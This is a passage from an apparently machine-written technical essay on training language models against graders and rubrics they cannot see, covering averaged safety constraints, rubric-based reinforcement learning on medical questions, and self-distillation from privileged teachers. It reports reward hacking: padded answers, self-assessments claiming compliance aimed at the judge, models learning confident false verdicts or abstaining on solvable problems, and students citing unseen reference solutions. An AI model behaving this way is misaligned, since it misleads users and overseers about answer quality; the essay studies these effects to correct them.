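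The evidence-based standard seems better for judging a blind policy, since such a policy can't follow the instruction "give the date the user meant". The objective standard is still useful for calculating the value of the missing information. A policy that could read the note would always pass, so access to the note is worth 0.30 per request, just as knowing the right shaft is worth one life.

### What "safe on average" promises

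Suppose a grader judges safety, and an ideal imitator predicts a 0.97 chance that the grader will accept a certain reply. If that reply were used 10,000 times, the grader would reject it about 300 times.

Developers often build averages into their safety requirements too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a standard approach that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to assign each output a cost $c(x, y)$ for harmfulness. The policy then maximizes helpfulness subject to

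$$\mathbb{E}[c(x, y)] \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted cost and the average runs over tasks and outputs. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show what can go wrong. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, with 0 as the limit, the average is −2.5 and the policy counts as safe, although the second answer is over the limit. They call this "safety compensation". One of the models they trained had an average cost below the limit from the start, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer. Training that penalized only the positive costs, so that very safe answers earned no offsetting credit, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

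Peng and colleagues call a policy "critically safe" if every one of its answers has a cost of at most 0. This strict rule prevents a safe answer to one question from making up for an unsafe answer to another. But the cost model's only inputs are the task and the answer, so the predicted cost of a single answer can still be an average over readers. Advice to fast could have a low predicted cost because it suits most readers, and still hurt a reader with an ulcer.

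Requiring acceptance in every case has problems of its own. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) says that its constraint holds on average, not for each output, because a limit on every possible response would make training brittle. In the date example, none of the three replies would meet such a requirement, because each fails under at least one note.

### Rejections that arrive together

The expected 300 rejections can also come from a 3% chance that all 10,000 answers are wrong. For example, a clinic's chatbot might tell parents how many millilitres of a children's syrup to give. The dose is right for the usual strength, but there is a 3% chance that the clinic stocks a double-strength version. The imitator correctly predicts 0.97, but either all 10,000 answers are right or every child gets twice the intended dose.

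The table compares this with two other cases that have the same average. In the first, the hidden fact is different for each use. In the second, 100 clinics share the chatbot, and each has its own stock and 100 uses.

| The hidden fact varies by | Expected rejections | Standard deviation | Chance of no rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 300 | 17 | Almost 0 |
| Clinic, with 100 clinics | 300 | 171 | 4.8% |
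| Deployment | 300 | 1,706 | 97% |

In general, if the acceptance probability is $q$ and the verdicts on any two uses have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number of rejections in $N$ uses is

$$N q(1 - q)\,[\,1 + (N - 1)\rho\,].$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation for 10,000 uses ten times as large as it would be with independent verdicts.

The averaged reward is the same in all three cases, so training on it does not discourage the policy from failing everywhere at once. Suppose all of a date service's users follow the same convention and the grader never accepts hedged replies. If the policy always answers "March 4, 2026", there is a 55% chance that every reply passes and a 45% chance that none does. If it instead chooses between the two dates at random, about half of its replies pass, whichever convention the users follow. Many developers would prefer the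 second policy, but its average reward is 0.50, compared with 0.55 for the first, so training favors the first.

Calibration is also harder to check when verdicts are correlated. Within the single clinic, the share of accepted answers is either 0 or 1, and neither figure is much evidence of whether 0.97 was a good prediction. Testing it would take data from many clinics. But correlated failures are easier to notice. Checking one dose against the bottle would show whether all the clinic's answers are right, whereas if the hidden fact differs for each use, someone has to check every answer.

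Rejections can also fall repeatedly on the same people, because many hidden facts are lasting traits of a user. If 1,000 people each ask ten questions, and the answers are unsafe only for the 3% with an illness, then 30 people receive all 300 unsafe answers. Mason suggests that when risks fall disproportionately on one person or group, choosing the option with the least bad worst case may be more appropriate than choosing the one with the highest expected value.

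### How bad the worst case is

An acceptance rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. As with the Pell Grant, a policy learns to account for the stakes only if the verdicts record them. Suppose one answer fails 3% of the time, causing a serious poisoning, while another fails 10% of the time but only wastes the user's afternoon. An imitator trained on accept/reject verdicts predicts 0.97 for the first and 0.90 for the second, so a policy learns to give the first. If a poisoning counts as 100 units of harm and a wasted afternoon as 1, an imitator trained on those amounts would predict an average harm of 3 units for the first answer and 0.1 for the second, and would strongly favor the second.

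Average acceptance, acceptance in every case and the severity of the worst case can all come apart, as the examples show.

| Output and standard for acceptance | Average acceptance | Accepted in every case? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates, if the note allows it | 0.70 | No | A rejected reply |
| Block neither shaft, if at least nine survive | 1 | Yes | One death |
| Block neither shaft, if all ten survive | 0 | No | One death |
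| Block shaft A, if all ten survive | 0.50 | No | Ten deaths |
| Syrup dose, if it suits the strength in stock | 0.97 | No | A double dose for every child |

Judging outputs only by their worst case would ignore the probabilities. Rescuers who judged their options this way would block neither shaft even if they were 99.9% sure that the miners were in shaft A. Blocking A would then save 9.99 miners on average, almost one more than blocking neither.

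## Evidence from models trained against criteria they cannot see

The date request allows only three replies, but a rubric for a medical question can contain thirty criteria, and an answer can try to meet all of them at once. If blind policies hedge whenever hedging scores best on average, training them against hidden rubrics should produce long answers that cover anything the rubric might contain. Several groups have trained models this way, and the models' answers to medical questions became roughly three to four times as long. It is harder to establish how much of the extra length is hedging.

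### Rubric-based reinforcement learning

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the standard procedure. Language models wrote a rubric for each training question beforehand. The policy saw only the question and wrote 16 answers to it. A judge, another language model, read each answer with the question and rubric, and decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

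In all of the rubric studies here, the judge sees the rubric, so it is a grader and not an imitator. These studies therefore test what blind policies learn, but they don't test the effect of training on a learned imitator's scores. An ideal imitator would give a blind policy the same incentives as the grader, though none of these experiments shows how closely a real one would match them.

The incentive to cover everything follows if each criterion only requires the answer to contain one particular remark. Let $v_i$ be the share of the total weight that remark $i$ earns, averaged over the rubrics that the question might have. The expected reward of an answer is the sum of $v_i$ over the remarks in it. No $v_i$ is negative, so adding a remark never lowers the expected reward.

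Suppose a hidden rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The policy can make five remarks that each have a 90% chance of being on the rubric and fifty that each have an 11% chance. Together, the 55 remarks always include all ten criteria. An answer with only the five likely remarks earns 0.45 on average, and an answer with all 55 earns 1. A policy with access to the rubric could earn 1 with only ten remarks, but making all 55 would not lower its score.

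### More complete but worse overall

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions. In the run described here, the training judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

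| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that an answer can fail by including something false or unwanted carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

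The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share of criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Hedging would produce this gain, because a disclaimer is easy to add and could be on the rubric for almost any medical question. As answers to the same question grew longer over training, they met more of the criteria that reward content, with a correlation of 0.53. For the other criteria, the correlation was about zero. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are only correlations.

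### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, with a different training judge. The test questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training raised coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each question, from 26.6 to 32.1. But it lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. A language model applied both sets of criteria, but in a separate check it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agree with one another.

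One test message is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge found that the reply failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires suitably urgent advice about getting care, without so much text that it could distract the parent from doing so. The other requires the reply either to ask for the missing facts or to give conditional advice for the likely situations. Conditional advice is a hedge, like giving both readings of an ambiguous date. The policy had learned to include a lot of information, but its reply still lacked the hedge the parent needed.

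The researchers blame the weighted sum, because easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it.

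They then kept the criteria but changed how the reward combines them. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If a group carries a share $W$ of the total weight and the answer meets its criteria independently with probabilities $p_j$, the group's expected contribution is $W \prod_j p_j$. An easy remark that meets one criterion therefore adds almost nothing to the expected reward unless the answer is also likely to meet the rest of the group. Their full method also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, so that the group earns no credit if the answer does something like delay urgent care.

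| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

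Grouping the same criteria recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, while a tighter length limit recovers almost none. The way criteria are combined therefore affects quality, but it has little effect on length. Every trained model without the tighter limit still writes more than three times as much as the untrained one. This makes sense if the policy is hedging, because a policy that cannot see the criteria can complete a group only by covering whatever might belong to it. Also, neither the grouped nor the ungrouped version penalizes length until an answer passes 4,096 tokens.

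Broad answers are worse in some domains but not in others. When the researchers applied four general criteria to several domains, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, the rewritten groups scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9), because answering those questions well requires some breadth.

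### Charging for unnecessary sentences

The weighted share of criteria met is a measure of recall, the same kind of credit under which giving both dates always scored 1. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added a measure of precision. Their method splits an answer into units of about a sentence. Precision $P$ is the share of units that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. With recall $R$, the reward is

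$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight.

This changes what a blind policy should include. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and an answer has $n$ remarks, of which $t$ are on a rubric with $M$ criteria. Then $P = t/n$, $R = t/M$ and $F_1 = 2t/(n + M)$. Another remark, with probability $q$ of being on the rubric, raises the expected reward only if

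$$q > \frac{t}{n + M},$$

which is half the current $F_1$. In the example with 55 possible remarks, the policy should now make only the five likely ones.

| Answer | Weighted share | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The five likely remarks | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| All 55 remarks | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| The ten remarks on the rubric | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ryu and colleagues used medical rubrics to train the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 scored the results. Without seeing the rubric, it also compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

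| Reward | Recall | Precision | Mean length (characters) | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted share | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Weighted share with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| $F_1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

With $\beta = 1.25$, recall was 35.8, no lower than with the weighted share, and the answers were less than half as long, even though the policy had no more information about the rubric than before. So hiding the rubric doesn't by itself make answers long, and the incentive to cover everything depends on extra text carrying no penalty.

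### When the reward favors a bluff

Covering every possibility is only one of the strategies that an average can reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that teach a model to make a confident false claim. They used programs to check answers, not rubrics. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" earns $b$ without any check. The answer "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $pr$ on average. Honesty is the better strategy when

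$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One code model started with $p = 0.735$. If $r$ is 1, a bluff earns it more on average whenever $b$ is above 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on two code models, on logic puzzles, and on school maths problems with a reward for abstaining. They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but most runs with a ratio well below 1 did. In the maths task, "I don't know" earns the certain reward, so a collapsed model gives that answer to problems it could often solve.

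The starting ratio doesn't always determine the outcome, because training can raise $p$. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs but recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's original success rate, so the model gained nothing by improving, and honesty collapsed in all four. Rewarding honest verdicts too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, after 100 training steps, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct.

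The bluffing models still had information about the right answer. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish the two kinds of logic puzzle. In ten collapsed models, when given a random puzzle of each kind, the same probe correctly identified which was which 92% to 99% of the time.

### Why the answers get so long

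Hedging can explain the long answers only if the policy can't guess much of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues provide good evidence that it can't. When they put the rubric in the original model's prompt, its score on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. In the corresponding training run without the rubric in the prompt, the score never exceeded 0.38. The original model could meet most of the criteria once it knew them, so it scored low mostly because it lacked that information.

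But a hedge should cover more criteria, and much of the extra text doesn't seem to. The $\beta = 1.25$ policy couldn't see the criteria either, yet it reached the same recall with less than half the text. Ryu and colleagues also show an answer about coughing from the policy trained on the weighted share. It ends with "Stay well!", starts again with much the same advice, and repeats this cycle several times. Repeated advice can't meet a new criterion, although it might give a lenient judge another chance to decide that an old one is met.

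Hedging and the weak penalty on extra text therefore both seem to contribute to longer answers. Uncertainty about the rubric favors adding a remark that might be on it, and because these rewards penalize extra text little or not at all, there is little pressure to leave out anything else. The other defect of a weighted sum is that easy criteria can offset a critical one, which explains the drop in answer quality better than the increase in length.

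Judge error adds to the length of answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the more accurate judge. GPT-4o-mini often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned its topic. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the more accurate judge. Since answers also grew under the more accurate judge, judge error can't account for all of the growth.

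Some added text is aimed at the judge. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one trained policy ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these claimed that the answer complied with the instructions. The untrained model ended 10 answers this way, and 1 of them claimed compliance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying such effects under controlled conditions, in which researchers plant known biases in the judge.

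An experiment with incomplete rubrics also suggests that more than hedging is involved. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. This changes the scale of the expected advantage of one answer over another but nothing else about it, at least before the algorithm standardizes rewards within a group. A policy that was only hedging should therefore learn much the same behavior with or without removal. But on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.4 late in training with half the criteria removed and 50.4 without removal, according to a stronger judge than the one used in training. The gain on medical questions was only 2 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that random removal makes it harder to exploit any single criterion, but call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

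False statements can go unpunished when the rubric has no criterion that covers them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. Adding the missing criteria doesn't necessarily make answers much shorter. In Ryu and colleagues' experiments, two general criteria requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and correct reduced the mean length only from 9,195 to 8,457 characters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a heavily weighted criterion about staying in scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, but the answers still averaged 10,600 characters. When criteria are summed, the others can outweigh an added one, whereas a precision term lowers the score for every unnecessary sentence.

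### Showing the policy the rubric

One way to test for hedging is to train one policy with the rubric in its prompt and another without it, test each under the condition it was trained in, and see whether the padding disappears when the policy has the rubric. With the usual reward, a null result would be hard to interpret, because a policy that can read the rubric has no need to pad its answers but loses no reward by padding them.

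A small penalty for each remark, the same for both policies, would solve this. In the example with 55 possible remarks, each unlikely remark adds 0.011 to the reward on average, so with a penalty of 0.005 a blind policy would still gain by making all 55, while a policy that sees the rubric would make only the ten on it. If both policies still wrote long answers, hedging could not be the main cause. Repeating the comparison with a more accurate judge would then show how much of the remaining text exploited judge errors.

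A rubric in the prompt might also change a model's style just by looking like a checklist, so a control policy should receive rubrics for unrelated questions. The experimenters could also reveal only half the criteria. If the model is hedging, its answers should then be shorter than with no criteria revealed, but longer than with all of them.

The RuscaRL result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is consistent with hedging, though it may look like evidence against it. RuscaRL uses the rubric to guide the policy while it generates training answers but keeps the weighted sum as the reward. The resulting model's answers averaged 11,900 characters, slightly more than with ordinary rubric training. But the model had to answer the test questions without the rubric, and its reward, like the others in that study, penalized length only beyond 4,096 tokens, so hedging was still a good strategy up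 to that length.

Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to the right comparison when they gave the original model the rubric. They report how well its answers scored but not how long they were. Measuring their length would be an easy first test, since it requires no further training.

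## Imitating a privileged teacher instead of a privileged grader

When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the original model's prompt, its score tripled without any training. This better-informed model could naturally serve as a *teacher* for a *student* that learns to copy it without ever seeing the rubric. The student would average the teacher's actions over the hidden data, whereas an imitator of the grader averages verdicts, and the two averages can lead to very different behavior.

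In the date example, suppose a teacher knows which order the user meant and always writes that date, so all of its replies pass. A student that sees only the request can't tell which date the user meant. It imitates the teacher most closely by writing "March 4, 2026" 55% of the time and "April 3, 2026" 45% of the time. Because its choice is independent of what the user meant, it passes with probability $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$.

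| What the policy does | "March 4, 2026" | "April 3, 2026" | Both readings | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the informed teacher | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Always gives the teacher's likelier reply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Maximizes the averaged reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

If $\pi_T(y \mid x, z)$ is the teacher's policy, the student learns

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, \pi_T(y \mid x, z),$$

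while a blind policy trained on the averaged reward learns to give the output $y$ that maximizes $\sum_z P(z \mid x)\, g(x, y, z)$. The first formula gives probability zero to any reply that the teacher never writes. The informed teacher has no reason to give both readings, so the student never learns to, although that is its best reply. A grader's hidden data does a blind policy no harm, but a teacher's hidden data can.

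### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy of it the *imitation gap*. In their lighthouse example, an agent starts in the middle of a line of cells numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent sees only $i$ cells in each direction. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it.

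An agent without that knowledge should pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn around if the goal isn't there. But the student never sees the teacher search. Until an end comes into view, the teacher says "left" in half of the cases that look the same to the student and "right" in the other half, so the student learns to choose a direction at random at every step. With $N = 20$ and $i = 1$, the search takes $2N - i = 39$ steps on average. The student takes $(N - i)^2 + N = 381$, because a random walk needs about the square of the distance in steps to cover it.

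Weihs and colleagues prove that the student always learns this kind of average, using the same argument that explains why an imitator predicts the mean verdict. The coin tossing requires training on walks that don't reveal the goal, such as the student's own. In the teacher's walks, the first step reveals the goal. A student trained only on those would take a random first step and keep going in that direction, so half the time it would reach the wrong end, where the teacher never went.

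In another of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first needs a ten-digit code and is worth 1. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and only the teacher knows which. The teacher always opens the best door, so a student copying it opens one of the last three at random, for an average of −2/3. Maximizing the average reward would mean opening the first door. In the experiment, copying the teacher earned −0.59, but training on the reward alone earned 0, because the agent never found the code among 59,049 possibilities. The averaged reward is therefore highest for the right policy here, but it gives the agent little help in finding that policy. Weihs and colleagues earned the full 1 with a method that copies the teacher only where a student could reproduce its actions, and learns from the reward elsewhere.

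They also varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse. Students were close to optimal when the teacher saw no farther than they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther. But the largest differences in vision didn't consistently produce the worst students.

Informed teachers also have no reason to gather the information their students lack. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of a classic problem with two doors. Opening one reveals gold, for a reward of 10, and opening the other reveals a tiger, for a reward of −100. Listening first reduces the total reward by 1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows, so it never listens. A student that copies it opens a door at random and gets −45 on average, while an agent that listens first gets 9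 (ignoring the discount for delay). In the date example, listening would correspond to asking the user which order they meant.

### A language model that teaches itself

*On-policy self-distillation* uses one language model as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains a problem, and the teacher's prompt adds extra information, usually a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes a training step roughly as follows.

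1. The student writes an attempt from the problem alone, up to 1,024 tokens in the original version.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself, but at each position in the attempt it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The loss measures how far the student's own probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. An update raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher favors more than the student does, and lowers it for the others. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

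The method needs no larger model as a teacher, and it gives feedback on every token, whereas a verdict gives one number for the whole attempt. In the original experiments on mathematics, it matched or beat reinforcement learning on verdicts while generating far fewer tokens. But the teacher's only advantage is seeing the solution, which the student won't have later, so an imitation gap arises at any token where the solution changes what the teacher would write.

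### The part of the loss that training can't remove

Let $h$ be the problem and the attempt so far, $q_z(a)$ the teacher's probability for the next token $a$ when its hidden data is $z$, and $p(a)$ the student's probability. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q_z(a) \log \frac{q_z(a)}{p(a)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions match. Write $\bar q(a) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, q_z(a)$ for the average teacher and split the logarithm:

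$$\log \frac{q_z(a)}{p(a)} = \log \frac{q_z(a)}{\bar q(a)} + \log \frac{\bar q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The second logarithm doesn't depend on $z$, so averaging over the hidden data replaces the $q_z(a)$ in front of it with $\bar q(a)$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, p)] = \mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, \bar q)] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p).$$

Only the last term contains the student, and it is zero when $p = \bar q$, so the best student is the mixture of all the teachers. The other term is the *mutual information* between the hidden data and the teacher's next token, which measures how much knowing $z$ would help someone predict that token. It is zero only if the teacher's probabilities are the same for every possible $z$. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar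 and Tourni, 2026) both prove versions of this result.

In the date example, the teacher's first word is "March" or "April", and the irreducible term is 0.688, the same as the ideal imitator's cross-entropy loss for "March 4, 2026". The imitator's loss is harmless because training the policy only requires identifying the reply with the highest average verdict. The student, however, samples its replies from its mixture, so it sometimes starts with "March" and sometimes with "April".

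Two features of real training complicate the result. Each problem usually comes with one solution, so a student could lower its loss further by memorizing which solution belongs to which problem. Developers also cap how much each possible token can add to the loss, and the mixture is the exact optimum only without this cap. Hossain and colleagues found that the usual cap removes at least 94% of the positive part of the loss, and with it the pull towards the tokens the teacher favors most strongly.

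Measurements are still consistent with the general account. When Yang and colleagues trained a student on a larger teacher that had no hidden data, the divergence between the two models fell steadily. Under self-distillation, it dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting value.

Hossain and colleagues also measured where the teacher's advantage lies. They cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter student's attempts at various points and had the same model finish them, with different information in its prompt. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

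| Extra information | Original attempt failed | Original attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Full reference solution | 77% | 99% |

The solution helps most on failed attempts, and that help depends on information the student won't have. About 72% of the student's training attempts failed, so most of the training was on failed attempts. With the larger 4-billion-parameter model, the figures after failed attempts were 67% with the solution and 50% without. The benefit of self-distillation also shrank as model size increased, from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 1.98 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

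Training only on successful attempts, and giving the teacher another of the student's own attempts as extra information, raised scores by 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points. This supports the idea that the student should copy the teacher only where it can. But the comparison isn't equal, because the method generates many more attempts. With longer training on more problems, ordinary self-distillation brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 63.6%, against 63.7% for the new method.

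### A perfect teacher from which the student learns nothing

The irreducible term can account for the entire loss. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the student must write a string of $T$ zeros and ones, and the grader accepts only all zeros or all ones. The student tosses a fair coin for each digit, so it passes with probability $2^{1-T}$, or 1 in 512 for ten digits.

The teacher scores the attempt after the student has finished it, so the teacher can look ahead. Suppose it reads the last digit of the attempt and recommends that digit at every position. If the teacher wrote a string by this rule, it would always pass. But the student's last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever digits come before it. For example, when the student has written 1, 1, the teacher recommends 1 in half of those attempts and 0 in the other half. On average, the teacher gives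 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, as the student already does. The loss stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69 per digit, and training doesn't change the student.

The task itself has no hidden data, since anyone can check whether the digits are all the same. A policy rewarded for accepted strings could learn to write only zeros after producing an accepted string by chance. The teacher is useless because it coordinates its digits using a fact that the student can't see.

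Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which something does transfer. Let $Q(h, a)$ be the student's chance of passing if it writes $a$ next and then continues as usual. The teacher's recommendation changes that chance by

$$\sum_a (q_z(a) - p(a))\, Q(h, a).$$

This is linear in $q_z$, so the average teacher's effect is the average of the individual effects. The student gains if the teacher's recommendations, averaged over everything the student can't see, favor tokens that improve the student's own chances. In the example, recommending 1 after 1, 1 helps as much as recommending 0 hurts, so the two effects cancel.

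Real teachers' recommendations don't cancel out completely. In the paper's experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average score on three maths competitions was 38.6% before training, 40.5% after training on verdicts alone and 42.8% after ordinary self-distillation. Letting the teacher see the student's whole attempt raised the score only to 43.4%. Also training the teacher to succeed where the student had failed, while staying close to the student's way of writing, raised it to 48.4%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method improved on the score before training by only 0.8 points in a single run.

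### "The reference solution says"

Some students start to write as if they could see the hidden data. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, then gave it a question about average prices without a solution. The model assumed a sample of nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values", and later reconsidered its result because, it claimed, the reference solution disagreed. Such references became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) also found that students wrote about "the given solution" when they had seen only the question.

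Yang and colleagues call this leakage and attribute it to noise in individual updates. On average, an update moves the student towards the mixture of teachers, but each update also contains a part specific to one solution. These parts average to zero, but they may not cancel over a limited number of updates, so the student could store links between problems and solutions. As the student approaches the mixture, the useful part of the update shrinks and the noise doesn't, which would explain why accuracy first rises and then falls. In their tests, leakage also increased when the student learned only from the teacher's most likely token, or only about its own most likely token.

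The phrases that mention a solution have a simpler explanation. Every teacher sees a solution, and averaging the teachers keeps only what they have in common. If they tend to mention their solutions, so does the mixture, and even a perfectly trained student would copy the habit. Counting such phrases therefore doesn't show that the student has absorbed any particular solution, and the student could have either remembered the nine prices or invented them.

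Testing for stored content requires a different method. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies membership inference, which tries to determine whether the training data included a particular record. Here a record is a problem with its reference answer, and the answer influences the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

Leakage doesn't always grow during training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase in the share of a student's attempts that leaked hidden data on TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Leakage also didn't cancel out the benefits of self-distillation for Yang and colleagues, whose model averaged 52.5% on five benchmarks, up from 51.5% before training. Training on verdicts alone reached 53.9%. The best result, 56.2%, came from combining the two, so that the verdict determines whether an attempt's tokens become more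 or less likely and the informed teacher affects only the size of each token's update.

Informed teachers may also all lack hesitation. A model that has been given the answer has little need for words like "wait" and "maybe", which often appear where an uninformed model checks its work or tries another approach. Like listening for the tiger, only the student needs this behavior. Robert and Qader cite a study in which models trained to reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy when the teacher was given solutions. In another, self-distillation raised the share of problems a model solved in one try from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%.

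The missing hesitation may not cause the lower accuracy, though. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, weakened or removed the loss at words that express hesitation. The students used these words about as often as before, and their accuracy did not improve.

### Which hidden data helps

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps if the student could reconstruct it from what it will see later. The idea comes from robotics, where a driving agent that knew the exact positions of everything in a scene successfully taught another that had only a camera, because the positions can be worked out from the image. In the terms used above, information that the student can recover from $h$ adds nothing to the irreducible loss.

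By this criterion, a bare final answer should be the worst thing to give a teacher, while hints, plans and comments on the student's own errors should work better. In one comparison that Robert and Qader cite, students scored 59.5 when the teacher was given the final answer, 63.0 when it was given nothing extra and 71.3 when it was given step-by-step hints without the calculations. But that experiment used a stronger model to teach a weaker one. In a self-distillation comparison, a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps beat the full solution by 5.27 points. Robert and Qader say the evidence only partially supports their ranking, and most of it comes from small models of one family.

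It is also easy to credit hidden data with gains it didn't cause. Zhang and colleagues wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 maths problems, all with the same final answer, and compared teachers given these references with a teacher given none. The table shows some of the accuracy gains for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 100 steps.

| What the teacher saw | Gain (percentage points) |
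|---|---|
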